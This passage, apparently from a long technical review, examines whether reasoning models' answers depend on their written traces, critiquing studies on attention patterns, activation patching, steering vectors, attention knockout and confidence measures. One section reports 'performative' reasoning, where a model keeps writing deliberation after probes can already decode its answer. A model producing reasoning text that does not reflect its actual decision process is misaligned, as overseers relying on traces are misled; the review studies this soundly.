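| Math problems | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Film-review sentiment | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Commonsense questions | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Science questions | 12 | 12 | 6 |
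| Medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Basu and Chakraborty call gaps of at least 7 points "semantic" and smaller ones "positional". They give the gaps as 7 to 19 points for R1-Qwen-7B, 7 to 15 for Qwen3-8B and 0 to 6 for Qwen3-0.6B, and conclude that R1-Qwen-7B, the model trained for reasoning, processes its trace most deeply. But the ranges for the two larger models leave out the medical questions. Over all five tasks, the average gap is 9.8 points for R1-Qwen-7B and 10.0 for Qwen3-8B, so the claim that R1-Qwen-7B stands out depends on its result for film reviews. The difference between these two models and Qwen3-0.6B, which averages 2.8, is more convincing.

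The threshold is also doubtful. The paper attributes it to a "natural break" in the data, but the gaps near it are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the first clear break is between 8 and 11. A threshold there would reclassify three results as positional, including both 7-point gaps on GSM8K, where Chen and colleagues found their clearest diagonals. With 50 examples per result and no margins of error, a gap of 7 may not differ reliably from a gap of 6.

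The test also does not show that the 29 percent of attention mentioned earlier was largely due to position. That figure comes from 15 math problems run on R1-Qwen-1.5B, a model the shuffling experiment did not include.

### What shuffling removes

Even a well-defined gap would not show whether attention follows content or position, because a shuffled trace still has most of its content. Suppose a head always gives 20 percent of its attention to the sentence containing the final result. If shuffling moves that sentence from the end to the middle, the total for the trace stays at 20 percent. The total also stays the same for a head that gives 20 percent to the last sentence, whatever it contains. The gap is zero for both heads, although the first depends entirely on content.

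Other experiments confirm that models can still use disordered reasoning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested how models extract an answer from a finished mathematical trace. Removing every alphabetic character lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. Accuracy was still 83 percent when all the natural language was removed and the remaining lines were put in arbitrary order. In *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) found that models answered substantially better with a word-shuffled explanation than with none. A model whose attention stays the same after shuffling could therefore still be taking useful content from the trace.

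A large gap does not show that the answer depends on the reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Qwen3-8B processes its reasoning even when that reasoning is "ultimately decorative", in that removing a step rarely changes the answer. They report the reverse for Qwen3-0.6B on math problems, where attention seemed to follow position but removing a step changed the answer 55 percent of the time.

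The evidence for this contrast is weak. The 55 percent figure is the same as the average the paper gives for a group of models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, so it may not describe Qwen3-0.6B. But the distinction is sound, since the content of a trace can affect a model's attention without changing its answer.

### Controls for attention from answer to trace

Shuffling the trace would directly test whether the diagonal comes from restating the solution if researchers tracked where each sentence went instead of adding up attention over the whole trace. Suppose a trace has five sentences and the answer restates them in order. An experimenter rearranges the trace as 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 and runs the same answer through the model again. If a head follows content, the part of the answer that restates sentence 1 should attend to the third place in the trace, and the part that restates sentence 2 should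 attend to the last. The correlation between answer position and trace position would fall from 1 to −0.3. If the head moves forward through the trace regardless of content, the correlation would stay at 1.

Another useful control replaces the trace with one from a different problem, cut to the same length. Unlike shuffling, this removes the information that the answer needs, while keeping the general form of a reasoning trace. Both controls hold trace length constant, and any comparison between correct and incorrect answers should do the same.

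Researchers can then repeat the analysis with value-weighted attention, since the value vectors are available for any model whose weights are available. To measure a whole passage's contribution, they should add the tokens' contributions as vectors before taking the norm, because adding the norms would count contributions that cancel each other out.

The choice of heads can also change the result. If ten heads out of a thousand had a gap of 20 points and the others had none, the average gap would be 0.2 points, far below any sensible threshold. In the "C is 0" case from Zhang and colleagues, the average over heads also did not show a pattern that was visible in a single head. But among a thousand heads, a few will show a large gap by chance, so researchers should select heads on one set of problems and measure the effect on another.

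## Experiments that change the model's activations

Shuffling a trace can show what attention follows, but testing whether the answer depends on the trace requires changing the information that reaches the answer. Zhang and colleagues did this by swapping the model's internal vectors at single positions in the trace. Chen and colleagues instead added a vector to the activations throughout the response and measured whether accuracy improved.

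### Swapping the vectors of one trace token

Activation patching needs two runs, usually called clean and corrupted, that differ in a controlled way. The experimenter copies the residual stream at one position and one layer of the clean run into the same place in the corrupted run. The remaining layers then compute as usual, and the experimenter checks whether the output has moved toward the clean run's answer.

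Zhang and colleagues built a task for this purpose from pairs of easy questions. A clean question might be "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?", and its corrupted version replaces "pentagon" with "hexagon". OpenAI's o1 wrote 200 such pairs, of which 103 had answers that were single tokens in all three distilled models. The team then dropped pairs whose responses were longer than 3,000 tokens. This left 59 pairs for R1-Llama-8B, 67 for R1-Qwen-7B and only 22 for R1-Qwen-1.5B, whose responses were often too long.

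Patching also requires matching positions, but freely written traces rarely have the same length or ending. The team therefore replaced the end of each trace with a standard phrase that states the result. They also gave each answer a standard ending that stops just before the result, and added padding tokens to the shorter segments. After this alignment, the "5" in one trace and the "6" in the other are at the same position, and the model's next token has to be one or the other.

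The outcome measure starts from logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. The logit difference *LD* is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. The team rescales it by its values in the two unpatched runs:

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{LD_{\mathrm{patched}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{LD_{\mathrm{clean}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

A value near 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a value near 1 means that the corrupted run now prefers the clean answer as strongly as the clean run does. (One passage of the paper describes copying in the opposite direction, but the formula and the results fit the direction given here.)

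In the team's main example, patching the single trace token that states the result raised this measure by up to about 0.5. They call the intervention "highly effective in flipping the answer", which is somewhat generous. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A value of 0.5 brings it to 0, so the clean answer's share of the two answers' combined probability rises from about 2 percent to half. That is a large change, but it leaves the two answers tied. Whether 0.5 flips an answer depends on the sizes of the logit differences in the clean and corrupted runs.

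Still, it is striking that patching one token has this much effect. The patched token conflicts with the question, which still asks about a hexagon, and with the rest of the trace, which presumably still says that a hexagon has six sides.

### The handover in the middle layers

The team repeated the patch at every layer, both at the result token in the trace and at the last answer tokens before the prediction. In early layers, patching the trace token had a large effect and patching the answer tokens had almost none. In later layers this reversed. The switch happened in the middle layers across the test pairs and with both standard phrases the team tried.

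We would expect this if the model copies the result from the trace to the answer position in those layers. Before then, the result exists only at the trace position, so a patch can change it only there. Afterwards, the answer position has its own copy, so patching the trace position no longer changes the answer.

The handover makes the patching result more informative about attention than the change in the output alone. Only attention moves information between positions, so some heads in the middle layers must have moved the information forward, possibly through tokens in between. These layers roughly match those where Zhang and colleagues found most reasoning-focus heads. But they patched the whole residual stream, not the output of individual heads, so the experiment does not show that the reasoning-focus heads moved the information.

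The effect was stronger when the planted phrase put the result in a "boxed" marker, as the answer does. The team points out that this repetition could activate induction heads, so ordinary copying may be involved. Few induction heads were also reasoning-focus heads in the team's earlier comparison.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), which studies prompted step-by-step reasoning, reports that switching off selected attention heads generally lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number of random heads. But in some failures, the model kept writing reasoning-like text and never reached the words "The answer is". A drop in accuracy can therefore mean that a head helped the model finish its response rather than that it carried the result.

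### Limits of a planted conclusion

The patched token is in a sentence that the experimenters wrote and that states the result outright. The experiment therefore shows that a model can take its answer from the last line of a trace. It cannot distinguish a model that follows every step of its reasoning from one that ignores the steps and copies the conclusion.

Patching at the first layer is equivalent to editing the text, because the residual stream there represents only the token itself. Replacing the vector for "6" with the one for "5" amounts to changing the digit. Patching is more informative at deeper layers, where it can locate the point at which information passes from the reasoning trace to the answer.

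The questions are also much easier than the ones thinking models are built for. R1-Llama-8B hardly needs a trace to say how many sides a pentagon has, so it can also get the answer from the question. The result of a long calculation is not apparent from the question alone, so the answer might depend on the trace far more than it does in this task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic format may not carry over to unconstrained problems.

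Alignment could also have distorted the sample. Padding can change which answer a model prefers, so the team discarded cases where the absolute logit difference exceeded 5 after alignment. If applied as written, this rule removes the cases where the model was most certain, which are the hardest to flip, and keeps those where padding reversed a weak preference. The paper does not report how many pairs remained.

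Patching an intermediate result would be a better test of whether the answer depends on the reasoning. In the triangle problem, one could patch the 13 where the trace first states the hypotenuse and let the model write everything after it. If the model still gave a perimeter of 30, it would not have relied on that step.

### How SRQ steering works

Chen and colleagues wanted to improve answers, not trace the path of a single token. They used a steering vector, a direction that one adds to a model's activations while it generates text. The usual way to find one is to collect examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, average the activations in each group and subtract:

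$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

If the average activation is (1.0, 0.4) for the wanted examples and (0.7, 0.6) for the unwanted ones, the steering vector is the difference, (0.3, −0.2). Real vectors have thousands of entries. Other researchers have also used steering vectors to make thinking models backtrack or to shorten their traces.

For each model and dataset, the team collected 875 correct and 875 incorrect solutions to training problems. They ranked both groups by SRQ score and kept the top 80 percent of the correct solutions and the bottom 80 percent of the incorrect ones, leaving 700 of each. From these they computed one vector from activations in the trace, which they added while the model wrote its trace, and another from activations in the answer, which they added while it wrote its answer. They intervened at a single layer in each model (20 in R1-Llama-8B, 21 in R1-Qwen-7B and 22 in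 Qwen3-4B-Thinking).

The comparison method, ordinary steering, uses 700 correct and 700 incorrect solutions chosen at random. It averages activations over the whole solution and adds the same vector to every token.

### Accuracy with and without steering

These are the results for R1-Llama-8B with vectors made by simple subtraction, as percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | No steering | Ordinary steering | SRQ steering |
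|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 85.8 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| MATH500 (harder math) | 85.6 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic problems) | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 87.3 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| AIME 2024–25 (competition math) | 41.7 | 45.0 | 48.3 |

The SVAMP results use vectors from GSM8K, and the AIME results use vectors from MATH, so the effect transfers to related problems. Chen and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways of turning the activations into an intervention. The better one raised R1-Llama-8B to 88.4 percent on GSM8K, 2.6 points above no steering, which was the largest gain in the three main benchmarks. Gains were smaller for a stronger model, R1-Qwen-14B, which went from 94.6 to 95.2 percent on GSM8K.

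### Which differences could be chance

On the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, an accuracy of 85.8 percent has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. By the usual rule, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

That calculation is too strict here, because both runs use the same problems. A better test uses only the problems where the outcome changed. Steering fixes some answers and breaks others, and the net gain is the number fixed minus the number broken. A net gain of 18 is convincing if steering fixed 20 answers and broke 2, but not if it fixed 118 and broke 100. The paper does not report these counts, but we can calculate the largest total number of changed outcomes at which each gain would still be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

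| Comparison for R1-Llama-8B | Gain in points | Standard error, independent runs | Net gain in problems | Most changes it could tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: none to best SRQ steering | 2.6 | 1.3 | 34 | about 300 |
| GSM8K: none to SRQ steering by subtraction | 2.3 | 1.3 | 30 | about 234 |
| GSM8K: ordinary to SRQ steering | 1.4 | 1.3 | 18 | about 84 |
| AIME: none to SRQ steering | 6.7 | 9.1 | 4 | none |

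A separate check by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how many answers steering changes. They applied SRQ steering to 100 solutions in which R1-Llama-8B had reached the right answer after explicitly reconsidering, and 3 became wrong. If steering made 3 percent of all correct answers on GSM8K wrong, it would have made about 34 wrong and corrected about 64, for roughly 100 changes. With that many changes, the gain over no steering is probably real, while the gain over ordinary steering is borderline.

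The AIME result is too small to interpret. R1-Llama-8B went from 25 correct answers out of 60 to 29, and ordinary steering reached 27. Even if steering fixed four answers and broke none, four changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all go the same way about 12 percent of the time.

The consistency of the results is stronger evidence than any single difference. Across three models, three main benchmarks and three kinds of intervention, SRQ steering beat its ordinary counterpart in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.6 and 1.4 points. The comparisons reuse problems and vectors, so they are not 27 independent tests. But they use six separate sets of training solutions, one for each model on GSM8K and on MATH, and six fair coin tosses would all land on the same side only about once in 32 tries.

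Some of the scores may be averages over several runs, which would reduce the error. Each MATH500 problem is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the paper's R1-Llama-8B scores of 86.5, 87.1 and 87.9 percent cannot come from single runs. The paper does not mention repeated runs.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Unlike ordinary steering, SRQ steering filters the solutions and uses separate vectors for the trace and the answer. Either change could explain the extra accuracy. Chen and colleagues do not report results for separate vectors from randomly chosen solutions, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

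Their ablations removed one half of the SRQ score at a time. On GSM8K, R1-Llama-8B scored 87.3 percent without the geometric measures, 87.6 without the semantic ones and 88.1 with both. The team concludes that the geometric half matters more, but the two ablations differ by about four problems out of 1,319 for this model and about three for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Every version still used separate vectors, so the ablations cannot show how much filtering contributes overall.

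A "same pool" test checked whether SRQ steering benefits from a larger set of candidates. In this test, SRQ steering used 560 correct and 560 incorrect solutions, filtered from the same 700 of each that ordinary steering used. It was competitive with ordinary steering or slightly better according to the main text, and better according to the appendix. If the main text is right, filtering adds little when the pool is the same.

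Filtering is also likely to have a modest effect because it drops only the bottom fifth of the 875 correct solutions. This moves their average by just a fifth of the gap between the average of the kept solutions and the average of the dropped ones. Unless the dropped solutions are very unusual, the filtered vector therefore points in nearly the same direction as the unfiltered one, which is the direction from incorrect to correct solutions.

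That direction can encode many things besides orderly reading, since correct solutions come from easier problems and tend to have shorter, less hesitant traces. Qwen3-4B-Thinking made too few mistakes on GSM8K, so the team added 200 incorrect answers written by GPT-5. The vector for Qwen3-4B-Thinking may therefore also reflect differences in style between the two models.

An alternative method in the paper shows that the gain depends little on attention. It derives its vector from the contrast between mathematical and ordinary narrative language in traces, without using attention. R1-Llama-8B scored 88.1 percent on GSM8K with that method and 88.4 percent with the comparable version of SRQ steering, a difference of about four problems.

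### Steering only the answer

If SRQ steering works by improving how the model reads its trace, it should help even when the model writes the trace without steering. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding the vector only while the model wrote its answer. R1-Llama-8B then scored 86.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 85.8 percent without steering and 88.1 percent with full SRQ steering.

The gain of 0.8 points is about a third of the full effect, or about ten problems. It would pass the usual significance test only if no more than about 26 answers changed in total, counting both directions. The paper also does not report whether the two conditions used the same traces. If the model wrote new ones each time, random differences between the traces could account for ten answers. Saving one trace per problem and generating answers from it with and without steering would remove that source of variation.

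The smaller gain fits the team's caveat that better reading cannot repair a wrong trace, but it also suggests that most of the benefit of SRQ steering comes from changing the trace. Consistent with this, R1-Llama-8B wrote "wait" 7.6 times per GSM8K solution under full steering, down from 9.4, while "check" stayed at 1.3. Less hesitation during reasoning might reduce mistakes regardless of how the answer attends to the trace.

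### Steering and attention

Chen and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream instead of setting the attention weights. The vector alters the queries, keys and values in every later layer, but it also alters the input to the feedforward blocks and can shift the model's prediction directly. Any of these changes could raise accuracy.

The team added its vector at layer 20 of R1-Llama-8B. Most of the model's reasoning-focus heads are in lower layers, so the intervention affects them only through the words the model writes next. Heads above layer 20 could respond directly, and the team's attention map for this model comes from one of those layers, so the pattern they describe might still have changed.

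Comparing SRQ scores before and after steering would show whether steered answers have more forward drift or more attention to semantic anchors, but the paper reports no such scores. It reports only accuracy, length, a few marker words and a small rise in the model's confidence. The experiment therefore supports a more limited conclusion, that activations from correct solutions with orderly attention work well for steering.

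### Blocking attention from the answer to the trace

A more direct experiment would leave the text unchanged and prevent the answer from attending to the trace. Attention knockout does this by setting the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before softmax, so their weights become exactly zero. No published study appears to have blocked all attention from answer to trace in a thinking model that reasons in text. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to single sentences in such a model, but they measured the effect on later sentences of the trace.

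In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use an exploratory method in which they set the attention weights of one passage to zero in a single layer and estimate how the probability of later text, including the answer, changes. Their main method deletes the passage from the text instead.

Other studies block attention to parts of the prompt instead. *CASE* (2026) stops the answer from attending to the instruction, so that the instruction can influence the answer only through the reasoning and the answer so far. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) removes attention to the question while a reasoning model generates its response. This sometimes made the model skip explicit thinking.

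*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports the largest knockout effect, in a model whose intermediate steps are vectors that nobody can read as text. On problems the model had solved, blocking the answer token's attention to all six steps and the markers around them reduced accuracy from 100 percent to 3.8 percent, so the answer clearly depended on that attention. But a text trace has many more positions from which a model could recover the same information.

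Another way to test whether an answer depends on written reasoning is to change a competing source of information. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) showed models a picture of two shapes and asked which was in front, then replaced the picture with one that showed the opposite order. When the models had reasoned first and their written reasoning was kept fixed, the swap moved the answers of seven models by 2 to 9 points, compared with up to 77 points when the models answered directly. After reasoning, then, the answers depended far more on what the models had written than on the picture, but the experiment does not show which attention links carried the information.

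An answer that depends on a passage can stay the same when its direct attention to that passage is blocked, because the information can reach it through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), another study of image models, describes this happening when the answer token cannot attend to the question. Tokens between the question and the answer already contain information from the question, and the answer attends to them instead. In a thinking model, the closing think tag and any text after it could relay information from the reasoning in the same way.

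Traces also repeat information. *Random Attention* (2026) examines methods that save memory by deleting stored tokens during reasoning, so the model can no longer attend to them. When the question was protected from deletion, keeping a random selection of trace tokens worked about as well as selecting them more carefully, because the trace contained enough copies of the information that was still needed. Researchers would therefore learn little from blocking one statement of a result if the trace repeats it elsewhere.

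### Raising attention to the closing think tag

Only one of these experiments changes the attention weights of answer tokens in text-based thinking models and compares different targets. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that save computation by inserting the closing think tag before the model has finished reasoning. The model sometimes keeps reasoning in what should be the answer and then writes a second closing tag. With one early-stopping method, this happened in 19.8 percent of R1-Qwen-14B's responses to MATH-500 problems.

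The team suspected that the answer tokens attended too little to the inserted tag, so they added a constant α to the tag's attention score for every answer token, in every layer and head. This multiplies the tag's weight relative to every other token's by $e^{\alpha}$. With α = 2, for example, a weight of 0.001 would become about 0.007.

Raising attention to the tag made resumed reasoning much rarer. Koh and colleagues' figures for the MATH-500 responses with and without the problem imply that the overall rate fell from 19.8 to about 4.6 percent, while the number of correct answers hardly changed (437 of 500 before, 438 after). Applying the same bias to the token just before the tag, or to one ten places earlier, did not have this effect.

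This is good evidence that attention during the answer can control what the model does, and that it matters what the model attends to. It also qualifies the view that think tags hardly matter because the model attends to them so little while answering, at least when someone other than the model has inserted the tag. But the tag signals the model to stop reasoning and contains no step of the solution, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the trace's content.

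### A possible knockout experiment

The same technique could test whether the answer depends on the trace itself. An experimenter would save a finished trace, block attention to it from everything that follows, including the closing tag, and let the model write its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested R1-Llama-8B on MATH-500 without random sampling, and it scored 94.1 percent with a trace and 77.5 percent when they made it skip its reasoning. If the answer depends on the trace, blocking should lower accuracy to about 77.5 percent.

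A fall well below 77.5 percent would suggest that the knockout had disrupted the model in other ways, since the model can score higher than that without reasoning. Blocking only the reasoning-focus heads, and then an equal number of other heads from the same layers, would show whether the heads with the clearest diagonals are the ones the answer relies on.

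## Whether the pattern shows that the model is certain

Chen and colleagues link orderly attention to correct answers and interpret it as a sign of "internal certainty". They argue that by the time the answer begins, the model has committed to one approach and needs only a few key passages to support it. Scattered attention would then mean that the model has not settled on one. If they are right, researchers could use attention to flag doubtful answers to questions that nobody has solved yet.

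### The analogy with human metacognition

Chen and colleagues' argument draws on work by the psychologists Thomas Nelson (1990) and Asher Koriat (1997) on metacognition, which is how people keep track of their own thinking and direct it. In this account, an object level carries out a task, while a meta-level checks on the object level (monitoring) and directs it (control).

Chen and colleagues treat the reasoning trace as the object level and the answer as the meta-level. They count forward drift as control, because the answer advances along one path. When the model returns to semantic anchors, they count this as monitoring, because it is going back to its evidence. Half of the SRQ score uses geometric measures for control, and the other half uses semantic measures for monitoring.

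The analogy with monitoring and control loosely describes the pattern and is not evidence about what causes it. Controlling a task means changing how it proceeds, but the trace is already finished when the answer begins. Monitoring involves a judgement, such as "I am probably right about this", and an attention weight contains no such judgement, since a model that copies a conclusion has to attend to it whether or not the conclusion is sound. An answer that restates an orderly solution would also show forward drift and anchors, however sure the model was.

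### Confidence before and after steering

To test their interpretation, Chen and colleagues measured the confidence of R1-Llama-8B on GSM8K with and without SRQ steering. Mean confidence rose from 82.8 to 84.1 percent, while accuracy rose from 85.8 to 88.1 percent. They define the confidence of a text of *n* tokens as

$$\mathrm{Conf} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \max_{a \in V}\, p_t(a)\right)^{1/n}$$

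Here $p_t(a)$ is the probability the model gives to token *a* at step *t*, and *V* is the vocabulary. The formula is the geometric mean, over all steps, of the highest token probability at each step.

Suppose the model writes "Answer: 30", which we can treat as three tokens. In one case, it gives "Answer" a low probability and "30" a high one. In the other, it gives both tokens before the number high probabilities but gives "30" only 0.60.

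| Step | Unsure of the wording | Unsure of the result |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer" | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| ":" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "30" | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two scores are identical because the formula weights every token equally. It measures how predictable the wording is as well as how strongly the model favours its result. It also uses the highest probability even when sampling picks a different token. If the model in the last column wrote "32", its confidence at that step would still be 0.60, the probability of "30".

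In a longer answer, the result affects the score even less. If the highest probability at one token of a 150-token answer rose from 0.5 to 1, a score of 82.8 percent would rise only to about 83.2. The 1.3-point increase would require more than three such changes in every answer. More likely, many tokens became slightly easier to predict, and most of those would be ordinary wording.

The score may also include the trace. The formula's notation refers to tokens that follow an instruction to give the answer, which would fit a short answer containing little besides the result. But Chen and colleagues describe the score as an average over "the complete generation process". If that includes the trace, steering could have raised the score just by reducing the number of "waits", because the next token is often hard to predict where a model might either write "wait" or continue.

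### What would connect confidence to attention

The result is two averages, without margins of error, from one model and one set of problems. The accuracy gain alone probably doesn't explain the rise in confidence. If it did, the model's confidence in right answers would have to exceed its confidence in wrong ones by about 57 points. So steering probably made the text more predictable.

The paper does not compare SRQ scores before and after steering, so it does not show whether attention changes along with confidence. Chen and colleagues also gave no confidence figure for ordinary steering. If ordinary steering raises confidence just as much, the increase does not come from selecting solutions by SRQ score.

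The obvious test is to compare SRQ scores with the model's confidence across individual answers, preferably using only the tokens that state the result. A simpler test would use the annotated solutions, because a few wrong ones showed the orderly pattern and some correct ones did not. If the pattern reflects certainty, the model should have been unusually confident in those wrong answers and unusually hesitant about those correct ones. Confidence need not vary with the pattern if it reflects a well-organised trace instead. The team published no token probabilities for these solutions, or for the problem about Grady's cubes, which they present as their main example of uncertain reading.

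### Certain and wrong

Even if orderly attention did show certainty, the answer could still be wrong. In the lemon-tree problem that R1-Llama-8B got wrong, the tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain. It yields seven lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, so the yearly profit is $7.50, and 90 ÷ 7.5 = 12. But after 12 years the tree has only paid back its cost, so the owner starts to earn money in year 13. A model could easily write a short, tidy trace that ends in 12 and be sure of every step. Its attention could then move through the trace from beginning to end as it writes the answer.

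In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) removed the last quarter of each response, had the model write the rest again and checked whether it reached the same answer. They averaged the results over problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On competition problems from AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, returned to its original answer 95.5 percent of the time when that answer was right and 61.7 percent when it was wrong. Correct answers were more stable for all five models on all four benchmarks, but many wrong ones were stable too.

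A confidence measure is *calibrated* if 80 percent of the answers to which it gives 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their measure is calibrated. After steering, average confidence was 84.1 percent, close to the average accuracy of 88.1 percent, but their confidence figure is an average token probability, not an estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

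Calibration would not be enough to identify wrong answers either. If a model is right 88 percent of the time, a score of 88 percent for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5. Iwase and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best-calibrated confidence measure was the least useful for choosing among several answers to the same question.

### Decoding the answer during the trace

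Researchers can look for certainty more directly in the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained "attention probes" to predict a model's final answer, whether or not it is correct, from an unfinished trace. An attention probe is a small classifier that combines one layer's activations from every position so far, using its own learned weights rather than the model's attention weights. It then gives a probability for each of four multiple-choice options.

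For the full DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the best probe predicted the model's final choice 88 percent of the time, averaged over all positions. A simpler probe that used one token's activations at a time did so 32 percent of the time, and an attention probe trained on random labels did so 28 percent of the time, about chance. The near-chance result with random labels suggests that the probe reads information already in the activations rather than computing the answers itself.

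Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. Forced answering interrupts the trace and makes the model choose an option immediately. The other method gives the unfinished trace to a second language model, which judges from the text alone whether the first model has settled on an option. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. The team calls such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing out deliberation after its answer can already be decoded. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

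The team summarised this as the difference in how fast the accuracy of two methods rises over the trace. A value near zero means that both accuracies rise at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe and text reader | Forced answering and text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
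| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is convincing for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. The team trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and did not retrain them for GPQA-Diamond, which alone could have made them do worse there. But forced answering shows the same contrast without a probe. The text reader's delay is partly due to its instructions to give no prediction when in doubt, but those instructions were the same for both sets of questions.

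In one trace, DeepSeek-R1's certainty changed partway through its reasoning. The question was what a print command written in Python 2 style would output in Python 3. The model first reasoned as if the question were about Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the matching option reached 90 percent. Around step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the trace and the probe switched to another option. At 90 percent, the probe was probably right about which option the model favored, but that option was wrong.

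The probe's confidence was generally well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1 on both sets of questions, but too high for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy.

The probes also support part of Chen and colleagues' intuition about messy traces. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or above throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses. These responses had 0.020 changes of course (such as backtracking or reconsidering) per step, compared with 0.045 in the others, so hesitant wording tends to go with less certainty. Within a response, though, changes of course did not consistently come just before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

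In every DeepSeek model that the team tested, including R1-Qwen-7B, the probe could predict the final choice almost perfectly by the end of the trace. None of these models gets every question right, so the probe must predict their wrong answers nearly as well as their right ones. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that commitment separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Most traces already contain an answer by then, which makes prediction easy, and the model may not be sure of an answer that the probe can predict. But if math problems behave the same way, the model has already chosen a result in nearly all responses when it reaches the answer stage, and the commitment that Chen and colleagues describe cannot explain why some of those results are wrong.

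### Predicting correctness from token probabilities

Token probabilities are cheaper to collect than either activations or attention, and they may say more about correctness as a sequence than as a single average. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network called NeuralConf to predict from this sequence whether the final answer was right. NeuralConf receives one number per token and never sees the question, the text or the activations. The number is

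$$c_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j), \qquad k = 20$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the *j*-th most likely token at position *i*. A high value means high confidence, which may seem backwards. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the other 19 have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With only two candidates, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would give a value of 2.31, and an even split would give 0.69.

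The team sampled 128 responses from R1-Qwen-1.5B to each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, 1,200 from MATH, and 1,200 from the science and math subjects of MMLU. They trained and tested NeuralConf on separate questions. On all three benchmarks, NeuralConf had a higher AUC than a simple average of confidence near the end of the response, and its AUC rose as the network received more of the end, up to 2,048 tokens.

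Liu and colleagues also found that the signal was concentrated late in the response. When they moved a 64-token window along the sequence, the AUC generally rose as the window neared the end. Their "trace" runs up to the final answer, so the last windows may include some of the text that this report calls the answer. If so, part of the signal comes from the same part of the response where Chen and colleagues measured attention.

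The practical gain was small. Weighting the 128 answers to each question by their NeuralConf scores gave 94.1 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 93.3 percent for a simple majority vote, a difference of about two correct answers across 300 test questions. On ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, the AUC was only modestly above chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but much better for a 7-billion-parameter model.

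A likely reason for the small gain is that a high AUC can come from recognising easy questions. Models tend to be both confident and correct on those, so a score that tracks difficulty looks good when researchers pool responses to different questions, as Liu and colleagues appear to have done. Such a score doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. Iwase and colleagues avoided pooling across questions by calculating a separate AUC for each one and averaging the results. The table gives the mean of their figures over four math and science benchmarks.

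| Model | Same answer after rewriting the end | Token confidence near the end | Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | Confidence stated as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

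Token confidence is a weak guide to whether an answer is right. Ministral3-14B had an AUC of 0.38, which means that when it gave a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, it was usually more confident near the end of the wrong one. A rise in token confidence therefore may not be a good sign by itself. Whether a model returns to the same answer was a better guide in most cases, but checking this takes extra computation because the model has to write part of each response again.

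### Predicting correctness from the text

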